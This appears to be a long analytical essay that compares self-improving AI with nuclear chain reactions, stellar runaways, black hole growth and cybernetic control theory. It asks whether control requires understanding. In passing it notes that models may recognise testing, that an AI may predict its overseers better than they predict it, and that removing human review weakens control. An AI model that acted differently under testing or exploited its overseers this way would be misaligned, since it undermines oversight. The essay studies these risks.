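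According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists understood most of the bomb's reactions extremely well, but this didn't help them predict the effect of the one they had left out. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons offered little protection because it rested on the same mistaken assumption as their central estimate. At Hanford, by contrast, the spare capacity allowed for errors in the theory itself.

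Scientists can reduce this risk by deliberately overestimating the danger wherever their knowledge is doubtful. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* explains that scientists at Los Alamos did this before Castle Bravo, when they examined whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They assumed, for example, that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. If Bravo's designers had assumed that lithium-7 might also react, they would have had to prepare for a much larger explosion. However, this method only works for effects that somebody thinks to include.

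### Dangers that people already knew about

SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, exploded on 3 January 1961 and killed all three operators on duty. They were preparing it for a restart after an 11-day shutdown. According to Hackaday's *The Deadliest US Nuclear Accident Is Not What You Think* (2025), the procedure was to lift the central control rod four inches to reconnect it to its motor. One of them pulled it out about 20 inches. The reactor became critical at around 16 or 17 inches and prompt critical at 20.

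SL-1 was designed to produce 3 megawatts, but its power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts for about four thousandths of a second, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. This released only about as much energy as the reactor produced in 43 seconds at full power, but so quickly that it threw the water in the vessel against the lid. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) describes this blow as the most unexpected finding. The blow reached pressures of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch and threw the reactor vessel about nine feet into the air.

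Nobody knows why the operator pulled the rod so far. It had stuck before, so he may have pulled hard and had it come loose suddenly. Boron strips meant to absorb neutrons had also deteriorated, which made the reactor more reactive than its designers intended. But the designers could have used known physics to calculate what would happen if someone removed the central rod, and they still built a reactor that one person could make prompt critical by hand.

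What Is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* concludes that withdrawing a single control rod should never be enough to start a reaction, and that machinery should limit how fast operators can withdraw one. These safeguards would have protected the crew whether or not they understood delayed neutrons. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, procedures also grew from two pages to thick books after the accident. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a rulebook is useless if nobody understands the danger, but once someone understands it, physical limits and even thick rulebooks can protect people who don't.

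At Chernobyl in 1986, the people who understood the danger were not the people operating the reactor. The reactor, a Soviet design called the RBMK, used graphite to slow neutrons and water for cooling. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so k rose, the reactor heated up and more water boiled. Nuclear engineers knew this effect well. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that some analysts suspected Soviet officials had accepted it to save on fuel.

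The operators were preparing a test of the plant's electrical equipment on the night of 26 April. Xenon had built up in the reactor, as it had at Hanford, and the operators withdrew many control rods to keep the power from falling. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the equivalent of 8 rods remained in the reactor, when the rules required at least 15, though the operators may not have known this. At 1:23:40 they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for a rapid power increase went off three seconds later, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

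Shutting down the reactor may have triggered the explosion. As the rods moved in, graphite sections at their lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, which briefly raised k. Operators at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed this in a test. Forgotten Chernobyl reports that they described it in a February 1984 letter to Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and several plants, including Chernobyl. Nuclear Engineering International notes that some experts think boiling coolant started the runaway instead.

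The first official account blamed the operators for breaking the rules. The IAEA's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put much more weight on the reactor's design and on how Soviet authorities regulated and managed safety. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency likewise concludes that the operators' violations weren't the main cause and that the industry had failed to learn from similar events. Soviet institutions understood enough to prevent the accident, but they hadn't corrected the design or made sure that the operators knew how an emergency shutdown could go wrong.

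### A reactor with nobody in charge

About two billion years ago, natural uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, became nuclear reactors. Uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, made up over 3% of natural uranium at the time, compared with 0.7% today. Groundwater seeped into the ore and slowed the neutrons enough for a chain reaction to begin. The heat boiled the water away, and without water to slow the neutrons, the reaction stopped. The reaction started again when the rock had cooled and water returned.

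Xenon trapped in the minerals indicates that one of these reactors ran for about half an hour at a time, with pauses of about two and a half hours. The reactors operated on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. French scientists discovered them in 1972, when they noticed that ore from the mine contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal.

At Oklo, nobody understood the chain reaction, took precautions or knew there was a danger, but negative feedback kept it in check because boiling lowered k. A chain reaction can therefore regulate itself safely without anyone understanding it, if its own effects lower k quickly enough. But Oklo's stability depended on its geology. In the RBMK, boiling raised k, and someone who knew only that Oklo had run safely for thousands of years could not have inferred that an RBMK would do the same. To know in advance whether a new design has the right kind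 of feedback, people have to understand it or test it carefully at low power, and a low-power test can miss effects that matter later, as happened at Hanford.

### How the comparison carries over to AI

| In a reactor | In AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor k | Reproduction number | Fermi could measure k far more precisely |
| Prompt neutrons | Improvements that take effect almost at once, such as a better scaffold | These probably run into a ceiling |
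| Delayed neutrons | Improvements that have to wait for training, testing or human approval | Companies can shorten these delays |
| Control rods | Limits on chips, experiments or the use of AI's own improvements | Nobody can operate them for every laboratory |
| Water that boils away | Effects that weaken the loop as AI improves, such as ideas getting harder to find | They may act too slowly or too weakly |
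| Xenon-135 and lithium-7 | Effects that appear only in more capable models | Researchers have no list of possible effects to check |

The row on delayed neutrons is the most useful because it suggests that AI could also have two thresholds. Suppose fast software improvements contribute 0.7 to the reproduction number, and improvements that require long training runs and human review contribute 0.4. The total is 1.1, so the loop sustains itself, but only at the pace of its slow part. The fast part would have to grow by more than 40% to sustain itself alone. AI's margin could therefore be far wider than a reactor's, where only 0.65% of neutrons are delayed.

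The margin could also shrink. Engineers can't change the average delay before a fragment of a uranium atom releases its neutron, but AI companies are working hard to shorten their development cycles. Every training run or review that they speed up moves part of the feedback from the slow loop to the fast one. If they replaced all human review with instant automated checks, for example, they would remove some of the delay that makes the loop controllable, even if the reproduction number stayed the same.

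### Was Fermi's advantage that k could be measured?

Yudkowsky first compared AI to the Chicago pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), where he emphasised how differently a pile behaves at a k of 0.9994 than at 1.0006. In both cases the intensity rises slowly, but at 0.9994 it eventually stops at a high level, while at 1.0006 it keeps rising. Readers objected that Fermi had a precise model whose predictions he could confirm, while Yudkowsky had no mathematical model of self-improvement.

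Researchers now have such models but lack the measurements. Fermi had to correct his estimate of k by a few thousandths. For AI, estimates of the strength of today's loop fall on both sides of the threshold. With that much uncertainty, nobody can bring AI to just above the threshold and hold it there the way Fermi did with the pile. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI developers know much less than Fermi did. It also makes the comparison weaker evidence that AI has a sharp threshold, because physicists established the pile's threshold by measurement and nobody has done this for AI.

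Physicists in 1942 had no full theory of the forces inside the nucleus, but Fermi didn't need one to predict how the pile would behave. It was enough to measure how often, on average, neutrons split uranium, escaped or were absorbed by graphite. A few reliable averages, such as how much each gain in capability speeds up research, might give us a similarly useful understanding of the AI loop, even if we still didn't understand how the models work inside.

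Averages work well for uranium because every fission is much like the last. Yudkowsky noted that self-improvement is less regular, because a program can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice. He suggested that the process would still have an average multiplication factor if viewed from far enough away. But a factor that held for the past hundred improvements might not hold for the next ten. Unlike uranium, a model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

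### Fuel and neutrons

In a reactor, the arrangement of fuel and control rods sets k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. During the first run in Chicago, the number of neutrons grew thousands of times larger while k stayed practically the same. In AI, however, the ability that grows also produces further growth, so progress can change the reproduction number itself.

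This could make an AI loop harder to control. If a pile started at a k of 1.0006 and each doubling of the neutron intensity raised k by another 0.0005, k would reach 1.0066 after 12 doublings, just past prompt critical. With the delayed-neutron figures used above, this would take less than six minutes. Fermi could leave the rod where it was, but an operator who did so with this pile would lose control. If each gain in an AI loop instead made the next one harder to find, the reproduction number would drift down and the loop would slow without anyone intervening, as the reactors at Oklo did.

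Fire may be a closer comparison, because burning produces heat, which allows more fuel to burn. Fermi compared a chain reaction to a rubbish heap catching fire. But large reactors also have some of this feedback, because heat, steam and xenon change k as power rises. Hanford and Chernobyl are therefore better guides to AI than the Chicago pile, which ran at too low a power for these effects to matter.

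### Two different nuclear jumps

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) separates the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought from a pile going critical, which is easy to confuse with it. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

Criticality explains very little of this jump. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, though chemical ones. Splitting a uranium atom releases about 200 million electronvolts, whereas a chemical reaction typically releases a few per molecule, and engineers had no intermediate energy source to use first. Grace adds that physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if explosives had improved smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress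 at the earlier rate.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the step from chemical to nuclear energy. A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement could still begin abruptly, as the pile's chain reaction did. But the leap from TNT to the atomic bomb is not evidence that the loop will begin that way, or that AI would suddenly become thousands of times more powerful if it did. The pile is not evidence of sudden growth in practical power either, since it was producing less than half a watt when its reaction became self-sustaining, and Hanford's first 250-megawatt reactor started up almost two years later.

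## The comparison with stars

The natural reactors at Oklo regulated themselves for hundreds of thousands of years. Ordinary stars do so for billions, although each contains more than enough fuel to blow itself apart. A few stars do explode, and physicists have a well-established explanation for why these run away while others burn steadily.

Writers on AI have borrowed from astrophysics mainly for two arguments, one about supernovae and limits and the other about black holes and infinities. The accounts below of how stars burn steadily and how fast black holes can grow come from astrophysicists who weren't writing about AI, so their authority doesn't extend to any lesson for AI.

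### Why an ordinary star doesn't explode

Stars get most of their energy from fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Its rate depends very strongly on temperature. Yoon, Langer and van der Sluys, in *On the stability of thermonuclear shell sources in stars*, show that energy production from helium fusion rises with roughly the 40th power of temperature at 100 million degrees. If the helium gets 1% hotter, it fuses almost 50% faster and produces still more heat. We would expect stars to explode if nothing counteracted this feedback.

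Fusion doesn't run away in most stars because of how ordinary gas responds to heat, as Meynet (2007) explains in *From stars to nuclei*. Extra fusion heats the core, which raises its pressure and makes it expand. The expansion lifts the layers above against gravity, which takes more energy than the extra fusion supplied, so the core cools and fusion slows. If the core's density falls by 3%, its temperature falls by about 1%, and the rate of helium fusion at 100 million degrees drops by more than a third.

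Conversely, a core that produces too little energy contracts, which heats it and speeds up fusion again. This negative feedback returns the star to its previous state after a disturbance in either direction.

### The same fuel in dense matter

No two electrons can share the same quantum state, so in a very dense core many of them must move extremely fast. Their motion creates a pressure that depends on density and hardly at all on temperature. Physicists call such matter degenerate. Extra fusion heats the core but barely raises the pressure, so the core doesn't expand and cool. The hotter fuel fuses faster, which heats it further.

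In stars above about 1.8 times the Sun's mass, helium ignites while the core is still an ordinary gas, and it burns steadily. In lighter stars, including the Sun, the core becomes degenerate first, and the helium ignites in a runaway called the helium flash. For a few seconds the core produces energy about 100 billion times as fast as the star normally does. According to *Structure and Evolution of Low-Mass Stars*, the runaway can end only when the core stops being degenerate. The heat eventually ends the degeneracy, the core expands, and the remaining helium burns steadily. The star survives, and its surface shows almost no sign of the flash.

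A Type Ia supernova is a similar runaway in a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. In the classical account (Blondin 2024, *Type Ia supernovae*), a white dwarf of carbon and oxygen draws matter from a companion star until it approaches 1.4 times the Sun's mass. Its core contracts and heats until carbon begins to fuse. At first, currents in the core carry the surplus heat away, and the star can "simmer" for several thousand years. Then a flame forms, and the explosion is over within seconds.

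The white dwarf's fuel is less powerful than the Sun's. A kilogram of its carbon and oxygen yields roughly a ninth as much energy as a kilogram of the Sun's hydrogen. The supernova releases about 2 × 10^44 joules, only about twice what the Sun releases in ten billion years. The sign of the feedback therefore explains why the Sun burns steadily and the white dwarf explodes.

It doesn't explain how much damage a runaway does. The supernova releases about four times the energy needed to pull the white dwarf apart. The helium flash has the same kind of feedback but releases only about 1/400 as much energy, most of which goes into expanding the core. Blondin notes that some white dwarf explosions are also too weak to destroy the whole star. Fuel therefore determines whether anything is left once the runaway stops.

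### How the sign can change

*Thermonuclear X-ray bursts* (2017), a paper on explosions on the surfaces of neutron stars, gives a general condition for a runaway: heating must rise faster with temperature than cooling does. Cooling there rises with about the fourth power of temperature, so if helium at 100 million degrees gets 1% hotter, it loses about 4% more heat but produces almost 50% more. The condition for self-sustaining AI progress has the same form, since research ability has to grow faster than research difficulty. In both cases, how quickly each quantity responds to a change matters more than its total amount.

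A star can pass from one kind of feedback to the other without changing fuel. If its core contracts until it is a thousand times denser, the core's temperature rises about tenfold, but it would have to rise a hundredfold to keep the core equally far from becoming degenerate. A core that keeps contracting therefore eventually becomes degenerate, unless a new fuel ignites first.

The arrangement of the fuel matters too. Helium or hydrogen can burn in a shell around a compact core, and a thin shell can run away even if it is made of ordinary gas. When such a shell expands, the layers above it hardly move away from the star's centre, so the pressure from their weight barely changes and the gas gets hotter instead of cooler. Yoon and colleagues calculate that a shell of ordinary gas must be thicker than about 37% of its outer radius for expansion to cool it, if the pressure of light is negligible.

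The feedback can also become stabilising again. On neutron stars, helium burns steadily above roughly 300 million degrees, where its fusion rate depends much less on temperature. Someone who had seen helium burn at only one temperature could therefore be wrong about how it burns at another.

### The signs of AI's feedbacks

Besides the software and chip-design loops, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a third, in which AI and robots build more chips. All three are positive feedbacks, and the table also includes feedbacks that oppose them.

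| What better AI leads to | Effect on further progress | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Faster | A shortage of chips for experiments |
| Customers pay more, so companies buy more chips | Faster, after a delay | Investors or customers lose interest |
| AI designs better chips | Faster, after a longer delay | Chip technology nears its physical limits |
| Researchers use up the easier ideas | Slower | A new method opens up more easy ideas |
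| Work that needs people takes up more of each project | Slower | AI learns to do that work |
| Governments become alarmed | Slower if they restrict AI, faster if they race | Politics |

The negative feedbacks in AI are weaker than a star's, which cool it down again when it gets too hot. If AI improves unusually quickly, nothing in the table reverses the gain, and ideas that are harder to find only slow the next improvement. Government limits could work more like a star's feedback, but only if someone chose a pace to hold AI to and could enforce it.

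The example of the contracting core also applies to the work that still needs people. That work limits progress today, but less so as AI takes over more tasks, so a steady trend could change the balance between the feedbacks. As with the simmering white dwarf, limits that have held for a long time might not keep holding. But the white dwarf's core heats up as it simmers, and AI researchers could likewise look for changes in the strength of each feedback.

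### Growth that limits itself

Black holes grow by pulling in gas, which heats up and shines as it falls. The light pushes back on incoming gas. At the Eddington limit, this push balances the black hole's gravity and stops it from pulling in gas any faster. The limit rises in proportion to the black hole's mass, so growth at the limit is exponential. *Black Hole Seeds and Little Red Dots* (Pacucci, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the mass then grows 2.7-fold about every 50 million years, so it doubles about every 35 million years.

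This seems too slow to explain some of the black holes that astronomers have found. One already had 1.6 billion times the Sun's mass when the universe was young. If it began as a 100-solar-mass remnant of an early star, it had time to reach only about 6 million solar masses. It must have started far heavier or grown faster than the limit for a while. Pacucci and colleagues write that "black holes have no memory", because astronomers can't tell from the final mass alone which of these happened. Similarly, outsiders who see only a company's finished AI can't tell whether it came from a single large jump or a rapid series of small steps.

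Black holes can exceed the Eddington limit because it assumes that gas falls in evenly from all sides. *Super-Eddington accretion in protogalactic cores* (2025) points out that light can escape in one direction while gas flows in from another. Alexander and Natarajan (2014), in *Rapid growth of seed black holes in the early universe*, examine another exception, in which the gas is so dense that it traps the light and carries it into the black hole. The growth rate then rises with the square of the mass:

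mass = starting mass / (1 − time / 35 million years)

The table compares this with growth at the Eddington limit for a black hole that starts at 10 solar masses.

| Time in millions of years | Mass at the Eddington limit | Mass with trapped light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 17.5 | 14 | 20 |
| 31.5 | 19 | 100 |
| 34.65 | 20 | 1,000 |

The formula gives an infinite mass after 35 million years, which no black hole can reach. *A Similarity Theorem and Its Breakdown in Atomic Black Hole Accretion* (2026) notes that a limited gas supply, feedback or changes in the surroundings will interrupt the growth well before then. Natarajan (2020), in *A new channel to form IMBHs throughout cosmic time*, finds that similar growth inside star clusters could end anywhere from 50 to 100,000 solar masses, depending on the gas supply. The growth law alone is therefore of very little use for predicting the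 final mass.

Even a short burst of rapid growth can have lasting effects. In one of Alexander and Natarajan's calculations, the burst ends when the black hole reaches only 600 solar masses, and the black hole then grows at the Eddington limit to 340 million. Without the initial 60-fold gain, the same later growth would take it only to about 6 million. A temporary speedup in AI progress could also have a lasting effect if later progress built on it.

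AI might have its own version of the Eddington limit if its output needed checking before use. If agents produced more improvements than a company's fixed staff of human checkers could review, the number of usable improvements per month would stop rising, which is a stricter limit than Eddington's. If AI also did the checking, the limit would rise as AI improved, and growth could be exponential. Skipping the checks would remove the limit, but mistakes would enter the next model along with the improvements. Nobody has shown that AI development follows this pattern, and the other bottlenecks might matter more.

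### A limit can still be high

One objection to an intelligence explosion is that machine intelligence has hard limits. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* gives the example that a computer able to design faster computers would not lead to infinitely fast ones. Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* similarly emphasises that AI systems are physical objects, subject to the physical limits of computation.

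Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in the dialogue about a pile without Fermi that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to arguing that a supernova can't be dangerous because it can't get infinitely hot. A bullet also has a maximum speed but can still pierce skin.

The reply works against anyone who infers safety just from the fact that there is a limit. But the helium flash has a limit too, and the star survives it. To know whether an AI runaway would be more like the flash or the supernova, we would have to compare how far AI could improve with how much improvement people could withstand. Davidson and Houlden's range for how far AI could improve, which is partly guesswork, starts at about a millionfold gain in efficiency. This suggests the limit isn't low, but efficiency doesn't measure danger directly.

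### Infinity at the event horizon

Some infinities don't correspond to any physical extreme. In 1916 the physicist Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates, the system used to assign numbers to places and times. A traveller falling towards the black hole never quite reaches the horizon by a distant observer's clock, but gets there in a finite time by their own watch. A change of coordinates removes the infinity at the horizon, but not the one at the black hole's centre.

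Ord applies this distinction to the earlier example of a system that becomes perfectly reliable. Its number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, but he calls this a coordinate singularity because its success rate only reaches 100%. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete might behave similarly. If that length became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or thinking creatively.

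An infinity that comes from the choice of measure can still mark an important change. The event horizon is a real boundary, and a traveller who crosses it can't come back. If AI became perfectly reliable at long software projects, companies might reorganise around it in ways that were hard to reverse, even though no ability had become infinite. Forecasters therefore have to work out what would change on the date when their curve becomes infinite.

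### Prediction without control

Astrophysicists can predict that the Sun will have a helium flash, but nobody can prevent it. Their models have also passed difficult tests. Fusion normally happens out of sight, but some massive stars lose their outer layers and expose material from deep inside. Meynet reports that the amounts of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in this material agree well with the models' predictions.

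This understanding gives astrophysicists no control because they have no means of changing a star. Fermi could use his understanding of the Chicago pile because he also had control rods. Understanding, however accurate, is therefore not enough for control. People do have a means of intervening in AI development, since companies decide whether to start a training run, but they understand the process much less well than astrophysicists understand stars.

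Good predictions don't require complete understanding either. Ruiter and Seitenzahl (2024), in *Type Ia supernova progenitors*, explain that brighter Type Ia supernovae usually fade more slowly. Astronomers can therefore watch one fade to work out how bright it really was, and so how far away it is. They used this method to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Yet they still don't know exactly which stars explode or how. The models they currently favour involve pairs of white dwarfs, in which the star that explodes has well below the 1.4 solar masses of the classical account. Similarly, researchers might be able to use the trend in AI test scores to predict the next model's score without being able to explain it.

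But the pattern in supernovae is more reliable than any trend in AI, because astronomers have observed many explosions. Blondin expects future surveys to find several hundred each night. AI has only one history, in which a few companies use similar methods and learn from each other, so researchers can't compare separate takeoffs.

Another difference is that AI companies, unlike stars, change their plans in response to forecasts and competitors, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. A pattern that held while nobody acted on it could therefore fail once companies or AI systems had a reason to change their behaviour.

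## Does control require understanding?

Astrophysicists understand stars but can't control them. The worry about self-improving AI is the reverse, that people will try to control something they don't understand. In everyday life this often works. A rider can steer a horse without knowing any neuroscience, and a farmer can keep one in a field with a fence.

People who disagree about whether this could work for AI often mean different things by "understanding". It can mean knowing a system's mechanism, which is how its parts produce its behaviour. It can mean being able to predict what the system will do, even without knowing the mechanism. It can mean knowing only the system's limits, which are the most it could do. It can also mean knowing its feedbacks, which determine whether the system amplifies or counteracts a change, how strongly and how quickly. "Control" also has several meanings,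 and some kinds of control require much less knowledge than others.

| Kind of control | What it achieves | With a horse | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Brings the system to a chosen state | Riding to the next village | Which way the horse responds to a signal, and roughly how strongly |
| Keeping within bounds | Rules out some states and leaves the rest open | Fencing it in | How high the horse can jump |
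| Stopping | Ends the process and keeps it ended | Tying it up | When to do it, and whether the rope will hold |

None of these requires knowing the mechanism, though knowing it may be the best way to get them. The farmer doesn't even need to predict where in the field the horse will go.

### The argument in steps

The case that control requires understanding can run as follows:

1. To control a system is to keep its results acceptable despite whatever disturbs it.
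2. A controller must therefore respond differently to different disturbances.
3. It can choose the right responses only if it contains a model of the system.
4. So people can control a system only if they understand it.
5. Nobody understands advanced AI well enough.
6. So nobody can control advanced AI.

The opening definition fits both steering a system and keeping it within bounds. The claim that nobody understands AI well enough depends on the state of research into how models work and what they can do. The steps in between are meant to hold for any system and draw on mathematical results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

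### Enough different responses

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby supplied the reasoning behind the second step in the 1950s. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that if a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results follow. To block every disturbance completely, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Passive buffering, such as the insulation of a house, can absorb some of the variety before the regulator has to act. This gives a lower limit:

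variety of results ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering

We measure variety here as a logarithm, in bits. Suppose there are 64 possible disturbances (6 bits), the regulator has 8 responses (3 bits), and buffering absorbs 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, so the system can still end up in at least four states, whatever rule the regulator follows.

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd prove a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of disorder beyond what it could remove without observing the system. If a system has 6 bits of disorder and a controller can remove 2 without observing it, the controller has to gather at least 4 bits of information to remove the rest.

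These constraints apply to anyone who hopes to steer AI with a few crude controls and little information. But they limit responses and observations, which are different from understanding. A regulator could work from a long list of disturbances and remedies compiled by trial and error, without knowing why the remedies work.

Ashby's law also doesn't apply to stopping a machine. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different results, but a working off switch turns the machine off whatever has gone wrong, so one response is enough. People still have to know that the switch works. The operators at Chernobyl wrongly assumed that theirs did.

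### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known support for the claim that a controller must contain a model is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory". In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light are the disturbances, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and a hit is a good outcome.

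For the proof, they measure success by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes entropy as low as possible. They then reason in two steps:

1. When the system is in a given state, everything the best regulator might do must lead to the same outcome. If two of its possible actions led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring the action whose outcome was already more common.
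2. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator may as well always choose the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each state of the system.

To see why the first step holds, imagine a greenhouse that is at 20 degrees 60% of the time and at 25 degrees the rest. The entropy of its temperature is 0.97 bits. On sunny days, the regulator sometimes opens a vent and gets 20 degrees, and sometimes leaves it shut and gets 25. It could instead open the vent every sunny day. If that raised the share of time at 20 degrees to 70%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator wasn't the best one.

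Conant and Ashby call a regulator with one fixed action per state a "model" of the system, because its actions are the system's states translated into another form. This is a very weak sense of "model". In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest good regulator is a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. It counts as a model of where the hole is because it has one fixed action for each location of the hole, even though that action is always the same.

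The title also overstates what the proof shows. Conant and Ashby note that some of the best regulators aren't models even in their sense, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, when working out that state is usually the hard part. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since an air traffic controller who made every plane crash would produce perfectly consistent outcomes.

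Wentworth then works out when a regulator must contain a model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, receive information in at least two stages, and keep what it stores to a minimum, and the later information has to be able to determine which of many tasks the regulator faces. A doctor, for example, might examine a patient in the morning but learn only in the afternoon which of many decisions to make. If the doctor can keep only short notes, the best notes contain everything about the patient's condition that could matter to any of those decisions and nothing else. Wentworth proves that such notes amount to a full set of probabilities for the patient's possible states.

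These conditions describe a versatile agent much better than a thermostat. *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent masters longer tasks. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of task length, it halves when the agent can handle tasks four times as long. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can observe only part of their environment or that choose their actions partly at random.

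### Controllers that mirror a disturbance

Control engineers have a more rigorous relative of the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle. Thobani sets out a recent version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, which makes four assumptions:

1. The source of the disturbances fully determines the state of the controller and of the thing it controls.
2. Someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out the state in which the source began.
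3. Regulation is perfect, at least eventually.
4. The controller receives only an error signal, so once there is no error, it runs by itself.

It follows that every state of the source has its own matching state in the controller. For example, when a car's cruise control holds the set speed on a long, steady hill, the error is zero, yet the engine still has to work harder than on the flat. The extra throttle must come from a number stored in the controller, which it built up by adding past errors. A steeper hill would have left a different number.

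In this sense the controller has a model of the hill, but the model is one number, and no engineer had to know about that particular hill. Thobani argues that even this definition is too broad. The spring in a bicycle's suspension compresses by a different amount at each height of the ground, and its compression stays constant while the ground is level. With suitable definitions, the spring counts as a model of the terrain under the principle. Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, which a spring doesn't do.

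Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept the permissive result but explain it differently. They call something a good regulator if, from some set of starting points, it and its surroundings always stay within the acceptable states. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. Even a doorstop can be interpreted this way, though its only "belief" is that the door is somewhere acceptable and will remain so. The interpretation is informative when the beliefs change with the evidence, as they do for a detective who eliminates suspects one by one.

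Conant and Ashby concluded from their 1970 theorem that designers should always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a regulator's model can be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that, for AI systems, the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

### Whose model is it?

Even a much stronger theorem would not show that people must understand a system to control it, because the model it required would be inside the regulator. Someone who buys a thermostat can control a room's temperature without knowing how the thermostat works, and a shepherd can herd sheep with a dog without being able to explain how the dog anticipates their movements.

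People could therefore delegate the control of one AI to another that models it well, but they would then have to control the second AI. According to the theorem about general agents, a versatile AI also has to model its environment. If that environment includes the people who oversee the AI, it may predict them better than they can predict it.

Ashby didn't think regulators had to know everything about what they regulate. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of his 1956 textbook, he also discusses very large systems, which people have to regulate without ever knowing them completely.

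### How little a thermostat needs to know

A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. An ordinary thermostat works without information about the weather, the number of people in the room or the physics of heat. But it depends on a few facts about how the room responds, and we can work out how accurately its designer must know them.

Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold. Once an hour, a controller changes the heating or cooling by the amount that its designer believes will remove the whole error. The table shows what happens if the designer was wrong about how much a change in heating or cooling affects the temperature.

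| True effect compared with the designer's estimate | Error after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 2° too cold | 1° too cold | 0.5° too cold |
| 1.5 times as strong | 2° too warm | 1° too cold | 0.5° too warm |
| 2.5 times as strong | 6° too warm | 9° too cold | 13.5° too warm |
| Half as strong, in the wrong direction | 6° too cold | 9° too cold | 13.5° too cold |

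The controller works as long as the true effect is in the estimated direction and less than twice as strong as estimated. That margin is generous, but if the designer gets the direction wrong, every correction increases the error. Control therefore requires understanding the direction of the response and its approximate size and delay.

### Steam engines and anaesthetics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work such an engine could do, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. So engineers built, improved and sold steam engines for well over a century before anyone had a correct account of heat.

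Engineers also controlled steam engines. In 1788 James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor from windmills. Its two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell did not publish a mathematical analysis of governors until 1868. Some governors made an engine's speed swing up and down instead of settling, like the overcorrecting thermostat, and engineers had to fix this by adjustment and experiment.

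A safety valve keeps a boiler's pressure within bounds only if someone knows how much pressure the boiler can withstand. Nineteenth-century engineers often didn't know, because poor iron and hidden corrosion could weaken a boiler. Boilers exploded regularly, and the worst explosion, on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,000 people. Steam power became safe through inspection, better materials and standards based on many such failures.

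Anaesthetics are an even clearer case of control without a known mechanism. Surgeons began using ether widely after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, researchers found that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are more potent. This pattern was useful, but it led many of them to the wrong explanation. Later work showed that these drugs act on particular proteins in nerve cells, but scientists still don't fully understand how this makes a person unconscious.

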